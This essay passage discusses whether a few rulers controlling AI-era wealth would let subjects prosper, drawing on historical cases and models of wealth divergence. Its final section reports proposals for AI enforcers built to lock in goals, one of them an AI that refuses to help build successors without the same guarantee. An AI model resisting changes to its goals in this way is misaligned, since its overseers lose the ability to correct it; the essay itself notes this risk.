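Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that people who seize power are probably less moral than average. He expects them to be more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He adds that humans sometimes do terrible things out of sadism or revenge, and thinks AI systems are less likely to do so.

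This kind of selection would make it even more likely that the ten include someone who wants an ever larger lead. If one person in eight is like that, as in the Dutch study, ten people chosen at random have about a 74% chance of including at least one. If such people are three times as likely as others to end up in power, they make up 30% of rulers, and the chance rises to 97%.

The factor of three is only an illustration, and Davidson gives no estimate. The strength of the selection would also depend on how the ten came to power. Someone who organises a coup has had to break promises and probably threaten people, whereas someone who owned shares in the right company may have done nothing unusual and would be closer to the average person in the experiments.

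People with dark triad traits also don't necessarily want others to be poor. A psychopath may not care how his subjects live, and a narcissist may want their admiration, which they could give while living comfortably. Such people would be dangerous to anyone in their way, but once they had secured their rank, they might have no further reason to be cruel.

Davidson argues that bad people often behave badly because they gain from it, and that a world leader with amazing technology and material abundance has less to gain by mistreating others. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about secure autocrats. The exceptions are again rulers who enjoy other people's hardship and those who want their lead to keep growing.

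Forethought published Davidson's note as rough work in which it had less confidence than usual, and neither argument includes data on actual rulers. The experiments can't settle the matter either, because participants decide only what to do with a few pounds or rupees. A ruler could enjoy winning a game and still hesitate to ruin billions of lives. He would also make his choice over many years, with advisers and rivals around him, rather than once and in secret.

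### What a decisive study would measure

A better experiment would keep the participant ahead in every outcome and offer choices that people with different desires would make differently. Suppose a participant has 1,000 and another person has 500. The experimenter offers a series of changes, each of which the participant can accept or refuse. The table shows what he would do if he cared more about his position than about the money involved.

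| Change offered (participant, other person) | Wants only to be first | Wants a larger gap | Wants a larger ratio | Wants the other to be poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 400, gain 300 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Lose 100, lose 100 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lose 100, lose 300 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lose 300, lose 100 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

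An experiment to test whether the desire for a larger lead fades should vary the lead and the participant's own wealth separately, since the French experiment changed both at once. Letting the participant choose how much of the other person's money to destroy would show whether he stops at some threshold. The other person should still have plenty left afterwards, because someone may be willing to take luxuries from the rich but not necessities from the poor.

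Each offer should come in two versions, one describing the change as destroying wealth and the other as allowing it. Choices should be secret and final, and the other person should be unable to retaliate, so that nobody destroys money out of fear.

The choice of participants would matter most. Researchers could compare people who had fought their way to the top of a company, party or army with people who had inherited a similar position and people who had wanted one but failed to get it. If those who had fought hardest were also the most willing to pay for a larger lead, that would be evidence for Davidson's worry about selection. The stakes would have to be high enough to matter to a billionaire, which may be why experiments so often use students in the role of rulers.

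## What ruling groups have done when those below could gain

Real rulers have made choices like these about whole populations, though never under controlled conditions. A tsar who refuses to build a railway protects his throne and also keeps his peasants far below him, so it is impossible to tell from the refusal alone which he wanted.

### How to tell fear from dislike of a smaller distance

One clue to a ruler's motive is whether he forbids only things his opponents could use against him, like the ruler who allows healthcare but bans spacecraft. Harmless luxuries are a good test. In 1363 the English Parliament limited by law the cloth and furs that people of each rank could wear, although such clothes would not have helped anyone overthrow the king.

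Timing is another clue to a ruler's motive. A ruler who blocked growth only because he feared losing power would stop once his power was safe, so one who continued may have disliked the narrowing gap between himself and his subjects.

Two other motives can be mistaken for either of these. A landowner may oppose factories because he profits from cheap farm labour, and a townsman may oppose a shared swimming pool because he doesn't want to touch the people he would share it with. The table shows how someone with only one of the four motives would probably act.

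| Situation | Fears losing power | Dislikes a smaller distance | Wants to keep his income | Dislikes contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others could have harmless luxuries | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it if it costs him nothing | Allows it |
| Others could have equally good schools or pools of their own | Allows it, unless schooling makes them harder to rule | Blocks it | Allows it if someone else pays | Allows it |
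| His power becomes completely secure | Stops blocking things | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |

Rulers' stated reasons are also evidence of their motives, but weaker evidence, because few people will admit that they want their neighbours to be poor. A minister can more easily admit at court that he fears a revolution.

### Emperors and railways

In the early nineteenth century, the people of Russia and Austria-Hungary stood to gain much from railways and factories. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce estimates of GDP per person, with the United Kingdom's 1900 level set at 100.

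| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 38 | 71 | 110 |
| Germany | 25 | 43 | 86 |
| Austria | 28 | 41 | 76 |
| Russia | 16 | 23 | 33 |

The emperors of Austria and Russia gave up tax revenue and military strength by holding industry back. Francis I turned down a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and his government tried to keep people on the land because it thought factory workers would spread revolutionary ideas. Under Nicholas I (1825–1855), Russian officials feared that industry would gather discontented workers in cities, that railways would let them move around, and that education would turn people against the monarchy. These are all worries about power, and nobody in these accounts complains that peasants might live too well.

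Nicholas opposed some railways, but in 1842 he approved a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, against the advice of most of his ministers. He feared revolt and could see the use of a railway that carried his troops.

After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, the new tsar, Alexander II, freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale, apparently because he saw that a backward Russia was easy to attack. Richer peasants would have narrowed the gap between themselves and the tsar as much in 1860 as in 1840, but staying backward had become more dangerous. This suggests that he acted out of fear, but a tsar who hated to see that gap shrink might also have preferred richer peasants to a foreign conqueror.

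The fears proved reasonable. Industry brought unrest to Russian cities, and a revolution followed in 1905.

In Britain, the landed aristocracy, which controlled politics, let industry grow and factory owners become rich, even though this reduced the value of its land. It fought much harder against extending the vote. It defeated the Chartists, who campaigned in the 1840s for working men to have the vote, and then extended the vote slowly, in stages. The House of Lords went on protecting landowners into the twentieth century.

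Germany is the most useful comparison because the same landowners first resisted industry and later allowed it. Early in the nineteenth century, the Prussian nobles, or Junkers, opposed industry in the east, where they feared that factory work would spread socialism. From the 1850s they allied with industrialists, and later constitutions gave them enough votes to block laws they disliked. Once they had this protection, they largely stopped resisting. Acemoglu and Robinson think the threat from industrial rivals abroad may also have weakened their resistance.

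Income could explain some of the difference between Russia and Britain. As Shchukin notes, landowning elites could also hinder industry because it reduced their rents. Russian nobles lived off the unpaid labour of serfs, whereas most British landowners had become commercial farmers with money in other businesses.

The figures also don't show how much the emperors' resistance reduced their subjects' incomes. Income per person rose almost as fast in Austria as in Britain, although the Austrian figures leave out the poorer parts of the empire. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich find in *New Russian Economic History* that Russia did significantly worse than advanced economies throughout its history, not just in one reign.

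### The Gulf monarchies

The ruling families of the Gulf have let their citizens become rich while keeping almost all political authority. By World Bank figures, GDP per person in 2023 was roughly $80,000 in Qatar and $50,000 in the United Arab Emirates. Citizens pay no income tax on their wages, and many have well-paid government jobs, free healthcare and help with housing.

The rulers paid for this out of oil and gas revenue that they could have kept, but they did not give up the right to decide. Although Kuwait has the strongest tradition of elected parliaments in the region, its emir suspended the parliament in May 2024 for up to four years, while leaving the welfare state in place.

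Fear seems to have made the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait more generous. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on things like housing and wages, and Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500). A ruler who mainly wanted to stay far above his citizens would be unlikely to have made them richer at that moment.

Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled neighbouring Oman from 1932, chose differently. He allowed only a handful of schools and almost no paved roads, even after the country began exporting oil in 1967. He was fighting a rebellion in the south and distrusted educated people. In 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help, spent the oil money on schools, hospitals and roads, and ruled as an absolute monarch for nearly fifty years. Qaboos gave up very little authority by making Omanis richer, so his father probably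 hadn't needed to keep them poor.

Rich people close to the throne were less safe than ordinary citizens. In 2017, Saudi Arabia's crown prince detained princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel, officially for corruption, until many of them handed over assets that the government valued at more than $100 billion. He may plausibly have feared for his power, because these men had the money and connections to support a rival. But they were also the people a prince would compare himself with, so he may have disliked how close they were to him in rank.

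Migrant workers, who make up nearly nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the Emirates, have shared much less in this wealth. Qatar's minimum wage, introduced in 2021, is 1,000 riyals a month plus food and lodging. The cash wage comes to about $3,300 a year, roughly 4% of the country's GDP per person. Many migrants still earn more than they could at home, but they have almost no chance of becoming citizens.

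Money is enough to explain this exclusion. If citizens are a tenth of the population, sharing their benefits equally with everyone would leave each citizen with a tenth as much. If the ten rulers acted like the Gulf's absolute rulers, their subjects might live like Qatari citizens, or they might have no more claim on the rulers' wealth than the people who build Qatar's stadiums.

### China since 1978

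China is a much larger example of people growing richer without political power. According to the World Bank, its GDP per person rose from about $156 in 1978 to nearly $13,000 in 2023, more than a fifteenfold increase after adjusting for US inflation.

The Communist Party gave up a lot of economic control to achieve this. It let farming families sell part of what they grew, then allowed private companies and foreign investment. It was much less flexible about politics. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping, who led the reforms, declared that the Party's leadership was not open to question. In 1989 the army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, to end the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Three years later, Deng toured southern China to revive the economic reforms, and growth sped up again.

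The government responded to the protests by crushing the demand for political power, and then it let people become richer, though some Party leaders wanted to slow the reforms. The Party could instead have made people poorer and easier to control. Its choice is what one would expect from rulers who cared mostly about authority.

China's leaders also let private citizens become far richer than the leaders officially were, although some leaders' relatives have made fortunes too. In 2020, regulators stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, a payments company, shortly after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. Around the same time, Zhong Shanshan, who sells bottled water, became the richest person in China, and the government left him alone. If the leaders had objected only to great wealth, Zhong would have been the more obvious target. Ma's company handled the savings and payments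 of hundreds of millions of people, and he had challenged the officials who supervised it.

The Party also had practical reasons to want growth. It needed to win back support after the poverty and violence of Mao's rule, and a richer China could afford a stronger army. So its choices are better evidence that rulers can tolerate rich subjects than that they will enrich them for nothing in return.

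### The swimming pools of Jackson

In the American South, white officials sometimes closed public services rather than share them with Black citizens. In 1962, Jackson, Mississippi, ran four swimming pools for white people and one for Black people. A federal court declared this segregation unconstitutional. The city then opened its parks, golf courses, auditoriums and zoo to everyone, but gave up its lease on one pool and closed the other four.

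Black residents stood to gain access to four more pools. White residents lost most of theirs, at least as public pools. The YMCA, which owned the leased pool, kept it open for white people only.

According to the opinions in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), three of the city's pools cost about $10,000 a year each to run. The two white pools brought in about $8,000 each and the Black pool $2,300, so the city lost about $11,700 a year on the three. Officials said they closed the pools because mixed swimming would be unsafe and would lose more money. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the closures were lawful, because the city had treated both races alike and a court should not strike down a law only because of its supporters' motives.

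But saving money was probably not the mayor's main concern. The city had accepted those losses for years, charging 10 or 20 cents so that as many people as possible could swim. After the closures, it kept maintaining two of the white pools, which now earned nothing. In 1962 the mayor had said of the pools that "we are not going to have any intermingling".

He also does not seem to have wanted Black residents to have as little as possible. In May 1963 he said he was seeking money for more parks for them and planned a new clubhouse and library. He also mentioned a proposed $100,000 pool for Black residents, but said the city could not go ahead while there was a threat of "racial disturbances". By this account, they could have had a new pool if they swam separately and stopped protesting. He would not have offered the pool if he had cared only about the gap between the races, and he would not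 have made it depend on an end to the protests if he had disliked only contact between them.

Closing the pools also warned Black residents not to challenge segregation elsewhere. Judges who dissented at an earlier stage of the case wrote that the closure had taught Black residents that "the price of protest is high". If officials intended that lesson, they were protecting their authority as well as keeping Black and white residents apart.

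Darity and McMillon (2025), in *The Matter of White Racism as Self-Sabotage*, doubt that poorer white people lost much. They argue that local governments subsidised whites-only YMCAs, partly with taxes that Black residents paid, so white people could still swim. In Jackson's case, however, the Supreme Court's majority found no evidence that the city was funding the YMCA pool. The YMCA pool was also a poor replacement for four pools.

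### Prince Edward County's schools

Prince Edward County, Virginia, shut its public schools from 1959 to 1964 when the courts ordered it to integrate them. Black students there had been among the plaintiffs in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools.

Most white children moved to a new private school. The state paid grants of $150 per child and the county another $100, and residents who donated to private schools got a tax credit. About 1,700 Black and poorer white students had to look for schooling elsewhere or stay at home, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Moton Museum's *Prince Edward County Schools Closed* describes how churches and Quakers set up some classes for Black children. A free school opened in 1963.

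Heaton (2008), in *Childhood Educational Disruption and Later Life Outcomes*, compared the Black children affected with Black children in surrounding counties. The affected children completed about one year less of school on average, but their material circumstances, health and rates of imprisonment later in life were not substantially worse. Heaton suggests that substitute classes may explain part of this. The other possible reason is that an extra year of school brought little benefit to Black people in southern Virginia at the levels of schooling they usually reached.

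The county could have kept white children apart from Black ones without closing the public schools, because white parents could have moved their children to private schools, as many did elsewhere in the South. Closing the public schools saved the county the cost of teaching Black children, and may also have been a punishment for the lawsuit. That makes Prince Edward the clearest case here of people blocking a gain that would have done them little harm, though the money they saved gives them a selfish motive as well as a spiteful one.

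### What white families gave up for separate schools

In *Southern Academies*, Graves Williamson and Withrow (2025) studied more than 650 all-white private schools that opened in seven other southern states in the 1960s and 1970s. They compared children who were school-aged when one of these "segregation academies" opened nearby with older children from the same county and with children from other counties.

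White children who were six when an academy opened were two percentage points less likely to finish high school, three points less likely to enter college, and two points less likely to be working or looking for work as adults. These averages cover all white children born in the county, including those who stayed in public schools, so they reflect both poor teaching at the academies and harm to the public schools that white pupils left. The study found no effect on Black children's education or employment.

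White children did worse and Black children did about the same, so the gap between them shrank. If the parents wanted their children to be further ahead of Black children, they failed. They did get schools without Black pupils, which suggests that they wanted exclusivity or separation more than a larger lead in education. But they may not have known that their children would do worse, because many academies were new and no outside body checked their standards. A parent who believed that a school was good was not knowingly giving anything up.

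### Skilled jobs in South Africa

South African law reserved many skilled jobs for white people for most of the twentieth century. A 1911 law allowed the government to do this in mining, and a 1956 law extended the practice to other industries. Black workers had much to gain from better jobs. Around 1970, white gold miners earned about twenty times as much as Black ones, and the average income of Black South Africans was about 7% of the white average.

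White people disagreed about the rule because it helped some of them and cost others money. Mine owners wanted to give semi-skilled work to Black miners, whom they could pay much less. When they tried in 1922, more than 20,000 white miners went on strike and fought the army, and around 200 people died. The strikers lost, but two years later white voters elected a government that sided with them and strengthened the job bar in 1926.

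White miners could have wanted this even if they didn't care about rank, because they feared that cheaper workers would replace them or push down their wages. A better test of their motives is what happened when employers couldn't find enough white workers, because a Black worker could then fill a vacancy without taking a white worker's job.

In the 1960s and 1970s, South Africa had a serious shortage of skilled labour. Employers increasingly moved Black workers into jobs once reserved for whites, usually while promoting the white workers to better ones, a practice known as the "floating colour bar". White unions sometimes agreed to give up tasks in return for higher pay, and the government tried to make sure no white person worked under a Black supervisor. The government began to abolish job reservation in 1979, though the last restrictions in mining survived until the late 1980s.

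This looks like a threshold desire combined with concern about pay. Most white workers could accept Black workers doing better as long as they themselves also moved up and stayed in charge, and they did not insist on the largest possible gap. But their wish to stay on top still kept millions of people in badly paid work for decades, because there were only so many better jobs for white workers to move into.

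Fear of losing power also shaped policy. White South Africans made up less than a fifth of the population and knew they would lose control of the government if everyone could vote. In 1954 Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge of Black education, told the Senate that there was no place for Black people in white society above the level of certain kinds of labour. He designed schools to prepare Black children for little else, which protected white jobs and made it harder for Black people to challenge white rule.

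### Du Bois's "public and psychological wage"

The sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois gave a famous explanation in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) of why poor white people supported arrangements that seemed to do so little for them. White labourers in the South earned low wages, he wrote, but received part of their compensation as "a sort of public and psychological wage". People addressed them with courtesy because they were white, and they could use the public parks and the best schools.

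This account includes a desire for rank, since people can be treated as superior only if others are treated as inferior. But much of the "wage" was useful in its own right. Police forces recruited from poor white communities, and the courts treated people from those communities leniently. White schools cost two to ten times as much per pupil as Black ones. A white father who wanted only a good school for his son would have had a reason to defend this system.

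Some later evidence supports the psychological part. Darity and McMillon describe an experiment in which white Americans became less supportive of welfare programmes after learning that their income advantage over Black Americans might be shrinking, even though many white people also benefit from these programmes. The segregation academies may be another example, if the parents knew they were giving up quality in their children's schooling.

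Economists disagree about whether white workers lost money overall from racial inequality. Reich (1978), in *Who Benefits from Racism?*, argues that it hurt them and benefited their employers, because divided workers were worse at bargaining for higher pay. If he is right, the psychological wage must have been worth a lot to them, or they didn't realise how much pay they were losing. Darity and McMillon reply that white workers often gained materially as well. After a rebellion in colonial Virginia, for instance, white former servants received land. If so, their support for racial hierarchy would be less puzzling, and weaker evidence that people will give up money for rank.

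The essay *Du Bois and the "Wages of Whiteness"* objects to using Du Bois's phrase as a general theory. He was writing about the South in the late nineteenth century, where he thought a "carefully planned and slowly evolved method" had divided workers with nearly identical interests. On this reading, the powerful had partly created the desire for racial rank. Some evidence suggests that this desire is not fixed. Zhang estimated from American census data that in 2000 white people who moved would pay $301 for a one-point reduction in a city's segregation index, compared with $436 for Black people. The white movers may have been paying for other things that less segregated cities tend to have, but they were clearly not paying for more segregation.

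Du Bois did not think a wage explained everything. The political theorist Ella Myers points out in the SSRC's *Beyond the Wages of Whiteness* that he also described white people taking a "fierce, vindictive joy" in Black suffering. People accept a wage in exchange for something else, so a better offer might persuade them to give it up. Such an offer is less likely to persuade people who enjoy others' suffering for its own sake.

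The poor white people in his account were not rulers, which suggests another way for rank to harm people at the bottom. A ruler who doesn't care about rank himself may still keep some people down to please the supporters he needs, since this costs him little money. Rulers who used machines for policing would need fewer supporters and so have less reason to do this.

### Weighing the cases together

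| Case | Rank costs others almost nothing | Rank requires others to be poor or excluded | Others can be rich but not powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Austria-Hungary | Poor fit | Possible | Good fit, since the rulers feared revolution |
| Britain, and Germany after 1850 | Good fit for wealth | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Gulf citizens | Good fit for wealth | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Gulf migrants | Poor fit | Partial fit, but money explains it too | Poor fit |
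| China since 1978 | Good fit for wealth | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Jackson | Poor fit | Good fit for shared pools | Partial fit |
| Prince Edward County | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| South Africa | Partial fit, since white workers allowed some gains | Good fit | Partial fit |

The third position fits most of the cases where a small elite ruled a country. Those elites tolerated or even encouraged other people's wealth when they thought they could keep power, and opposed it when they thought they couldn't. The cases also support the first position on one point, because none of these elites seems to have wanted ordinary people to be poor for its own sake. But they guarded their political rank fiercely, which greatly harmed their subjects.

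The second position is strongest where a large group defended its standing against people living nearby. I think the distance in rank between the groups matters here. A poor white labourer in Mississippi had little besides his race to place him above his Black neighbour, so he could easily imagine the neighbour overtaking him. The emir of Qatar has no such worry about a Qatari dentist. If distance does matter, ten rulers with a galaxy's worth of stars each would be more like the emir. The people just below them, such as their relatives and senior staff, might behave more like the labourer and press the rulers to keep everyone else out.

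A less reassuring possibility is that the elites in the first group of cases tolerated other people's wealth only because they needed it. Growth gave China's leaders a stronger country and Britain's aristocrats a larger empire. White voters in Jackson got nothing comparable from letting Black residents swim in their pools, and they blocked gains when they could do so without giving up much.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

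All of these rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and feared revolt, whereas the ten would not. This dependence sometimes helped the people below, as when Gulf rulers raised spending in 2011, and sometimes hurt them, as when Russian nobles lived off serfs. Rulers without it could therefore treat people better or worse.

These cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Historians write about a town that closed its pools more often than about one that quietly opened them. The list of countries where people became rich but not powerful is biased in a similar way. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich under authoritarian governments too, but both became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, so nobody now lists them as examples of rulers who kept control. Including them makes wealth look more dangerous to rulers, and might give future rulers a reason to keep others from getting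 rich.

Past rulers were also deciding whether to allow gains that were tiny compared with those from space. China's rise was one of the largest in history, and it multiplied average income by less than a hundred, even before adjusting for inflation.

No ruler has been both completely secure and without any use for his subjects. Gulf rulers come closest, because oil and gas fund their governments with little help from citizens' taxes. They have been generous to their citizens, who are few and whose loyalty they still need. They have given migrant workers, whose loyalty they need much less, little more than wages. Rulers with enough machines to do the migrants' work would have no reason to pay even those wages.

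## Whether a fixed share would last

Suppose the ten rulers offer more than wages and promise their subjects a permanent 0.01% share of the cosmic endowment. Even light takes about two and a half million years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so the promise would have to last far longer than any government in history. Even if nobody broke it, small differences in how much people save or how many children they have could make it fail over thousands of years.

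### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a ruler starts with *R* times as much as a subject. His wealth grows at a rate of *g* a year and the subject's grows faster, at *h*. The ratio between them shrinks by the same proportion every year, so its natural logarithm, ln *R*, falls by *h* − *g* each year. The two are level when the logarithm reaches zero, which takes

*t* = ln *R*/(*h* − *g*)

If the ruler starts a trillion times as rich as a subject, ln *R* is about 27.6. If the subject's wealth then grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the ruler's, the subject catches up after 27.6/0.01, or about 2,760 years. The table gives the number of years for other cases.

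| Ruler's initial lead | Subject grows 0.1 points faster | 1 point faster | 5 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2,300 | 230 | 46 |
| 1,000 times | 6,900 | 690 | 140 |
| 1 billion times | 20,700 | 2,070 | 410 |
| 1 trillion times | 27,600 | 2,760 | 550 |

A lead's duration grows much more slowly than its size. A trillionfold lead is a billion times larger than a thousandfold lead but lasts only four times as long.

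Fortunes can't grow at these rates forever, because the stars run out. But the formula also works when fortunes shrink. If a ruler burns 1% of his remaining fuel every year on monuments, and a frugal subject uses almost none, their fortunes will be equal after the same 2,760 years. With 8 billion subjects, a ruler would eventually lose first place if even one of them were that frugal.

Children could end a lead faster. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that large families have historically broken up large fortunes. If a tycoon and each of his descendants have four children, each person inherits a quarter as much as their parent did. A trillionfold lead would disappear in about 20 generations if the subjects' fortunes were not also divided. A ruler who lived forever and had no children would not have to divide his fortune.

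### Why subjects are more likely to fall behind

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect wealth to drift in the opposite direction. They argue that production has so far needed both capital and labour. Extra hammers are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them, and workers are worth more when hammers are plentiful. So when rich people accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once machines can replace workers, this no longer happens, and people's incomes depend on what they own.

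Income inequality would then stabilize only if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and had no sudden gains or losses. Even then, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient might be about 0.95, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

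They expect inequality to keep growing instead, because rich people tend to save more and earn better returns. Some of the best investments are open only to large investors. In the United States, small savers can't easily buy shares in private firms, which held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

A small advantage again has large effects. If the subjects together start with half of all wealth, and the rulers' wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster, the subjects hold less than 0.005% after 1,000 years.

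A falling share doesn't make anyone poorer while the total is growing quickly, unless people are selling their stars to pay for what they consume. Today, someone who wastes an inheritance can get a job, but in a world without wages, a family that sold its stars could probably never buy them back.

The rulers' shares would drift apart too. Trammell and Patel explain that, under simplified conditions, even people who save at the same rate end up unequal if they take different risks. Almost everything eventually belongs to those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which sets how much to bet so as to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. So ten rulers who began as equals would probably not stay equal, and those who fell behind might try to catch up by taking their subjects' stars.

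### A ceiling without a floor

A ruler can stay ahead of a frugal subject by being just as frugal. But if he prefers to display his rank by spending, he has to limit how much his subjects accumulate. He could confiscate wealth above a certain amount or tax the fastest-growing fortunes. If a subject's wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the ruler's, a yearly tax of about 1% of that wealth keeps the ratio between their fortunes constant.

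The height of this ceiling depends on how large a lead the ruler wants. A ruler with 10¹⁹ stars who wants to be 1,000 times as rich as anyone else can let each subject own up to 10¹⁶. If a subject started with 1.25 million stars and their wealth grew 1 percentage point a year faster than the ruler's, they would take almost 2,300 years to reach a thousandth of his fortune. If the ruler wants to be a trillion times as rich, the ceiling is only 10 million stars, and the same subject would reach it in about 200 years.

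Both ceilings are far above anything a person needs. But a ceiling only limits how much subjects may have, so it would allow them to have nothing.

Keeping the poorest from falling below some minimum level of wealth requires a separate rule. Trammell and Patel consider two limits on spending. A minimum rate of spending would stop the wealth of the most frugal people from outgrowing everyone else's, while a maximum rate would stop the poorest from using up the assets that they and their descendants have to live on forever. A ruler who wants to protect his rank has a reason to impose the minimum rate on his subjects, but he would have a reason to impose the maximum rate only if he also cared what happened to them.

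### More people, fewer stars each

Population growth could use up the subjects' share even if nobody took any stars from them. If they start with 1.25 million stars per person and their population doubles every century, they will have about one star per person after 20 doublings, or about 2,000 years.

Even if the rulers kept almost nothing and each person started with 12.5 billion stars, population growth would reduce this to one star each only 13 doublings, or about 1,300 years, later than under the less generous division. One star each is still a great deal, and at the same growth rate it would take another 3,300 years for the subjects to become as crowded as people are today.

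In practice, the shortage would come much sooner. A traveller moving at the speed of light would cross only about a fiftieth of the Milky Way in 2,000 years, so most of the promised stars would still be out of reach.

Who loses as the population grows depends on how the subjects divide their share. Suppose half of them belong to families that double in size every century, and the other half to families that stay the same size. If each family divides its own stars, then after 1,000 years members of the growing families have about 1,200 each and the others still have 1.25 million each. If the stars are divided equally among everyone instead, each person has about 2,400, and the families that stayed the same size lose almost all of theirs to the growing ones. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest and the median income, the future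 could belong to whoever had the most children.

No ruler would object to this dilution on grounds of rank, because the ruler's lead over each subject grows when each subject has fewer stars. A ruler who wanted the largest possible ratio between their own stars and each subject's might even pay people to have children.

### Who counts as a subject

Digital minds could dilute a fixed share in weeks. Suppose one mind copies itself every day and all its copies do the same. After 33 days there would be more than 8 billion. If each counted as a subject with an equal claim, they would own more than half of everything promised to the human population.

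Bostrom and colleagues discuss how a society could prevent this. In rich countries today, people can have as many children as they like, and the state steps in when parents can't support them. That system would collapse if parents could make any number of children. One alternative is to require anyone who creates a mind to first set aside enough wealth to give it a good life without further help. A person with 1.25 million stars could create a great many minds, but would have to provide for them from her own stars. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some offspring without this provision while the economy keeps growing, as long as the population grows no faster than the economy.

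They suggest a similar rule for votes. If a voter creates a copy or has a child, the two split the original vote, so the family's total influence stays the same. Applied to stars, this is the rule under which each family divides its own share.

A ruler could exploit a careless definition of "subject". Suppose he promises 0.01% of the endowment to his subjects and then creates a trillion obedient digital ones. He has kept his word, but the original 8 billion people get less than 1% of what he promised. Limiting the share to people alive at the start and their heirs would prevent this, but it would also exclude digital minds who might be able to suffer and have as good a claim as anyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such minds may be easy to overlook because they run unseen inside a processor.

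### Promises to people without power

All of these rules are useless to the subjects if the rulers can cancel them. Suppose that, before the rulers' machines are ready, an uprising would have a 30% chance of success. The rulers would promise a share of space to avoid that risk. Once the machines are ready, the chance falls to zero and the rulers gain nothing by keeping the promise. The subjects can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to them even if the rulers mean it when they make it.

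This is a commitment problem, in which someone would benefit from binding himself now but can't. The same problem prevents Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler from safely selling his power, because the buyers can't bind themselves to pay him once he gives it up.

The rulers might hold one another to the promise. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of robots cooperate only with owners who make a yearly payment to the rest of the population. Suppose cooperation is worth 1% of a ruler's wealth each year and the payment costs him 0.01%. He pays as long as the other nine would otherwise stop cooperating with him. But all ten would be slightly richer if they agreed to stop paying and kept cooperating. Trammell and Ho recognise that the owners could renegotiate in this way, and know of nobody who proposes relying on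 such an equilibrium.

They also warn against assuming that payments to people without economic power must end. Almost every developed country supports elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value much. But in most of these countries, the recipients and their relatives can vote.

Citizens' share would be more secure if they had something to withhold. Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen valuable machinery, along with a switch that can shut it down or destroy it. Turning it off would work like a strike. But a ruler who cares about final authority would be reluctant to give 8 billion people a way to put pressure on him.

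Trammell and Patel likewise suggest that people no longer needed for production could keep some power if they could still destroy things. A commenter on their essay replies that this could make matters worse. Biological weapons, for example, threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and a state that feared its population would have a reason to shrink or confine it.

### AI systems as enforcers

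AI helps to create the commitment problem, but it might also solve it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, people could build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Such an institution would first need a lasting record of its purpose. A written contract can't cover every case, such as whether a copied mind counts as a subject. The builders could preserve AI systems that had talked through many difficult cases with the people who made the agreement. To reduce errors, they could store several copies and go by the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%.

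The AI systems would also have to keep the goal of carrying out the agreement, but what they learned over the centuries might change that. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions, or letting many copies with different experiences vote. The institution would also need enough military power and surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival force or escaping into space.

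People who didn't trust one another could design such systems together, build a compromise into them and arm them to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* also suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. The subjects would then not need power of their own to hold the rulers to a fixed share, provided they had the enforcement system built before they lost the power they have now.

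Distance makes enforcement harder, because news of a theft in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. The AI could overpower anyone in the colony and would stop the colonists from seizing others' resources. People in different star systems could also ask it to enforce contracts between them.

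These proposals require AI systems that reliably do what their builders intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build them, and they argue only that the proposed institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to create them.

The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* discusses a system that refuses to help build its successor unless the successor contains the same guarantee, and says this would probably be extremely difficult. If the guarantee had a 99% chance of surviving each handover, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. The method would also deliberately make an AI system's goals harder to change, and many researchers think being able to change them is necessary for preventing accidents.

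Extra copies offer less protection if they share a flaw, because the calculation about majorities assumes that errors are independent. Forethought worries that a single bug could affect every nightwatchman at once. Using many designs would reduce this risk but increase the chance that at least one was faulty.

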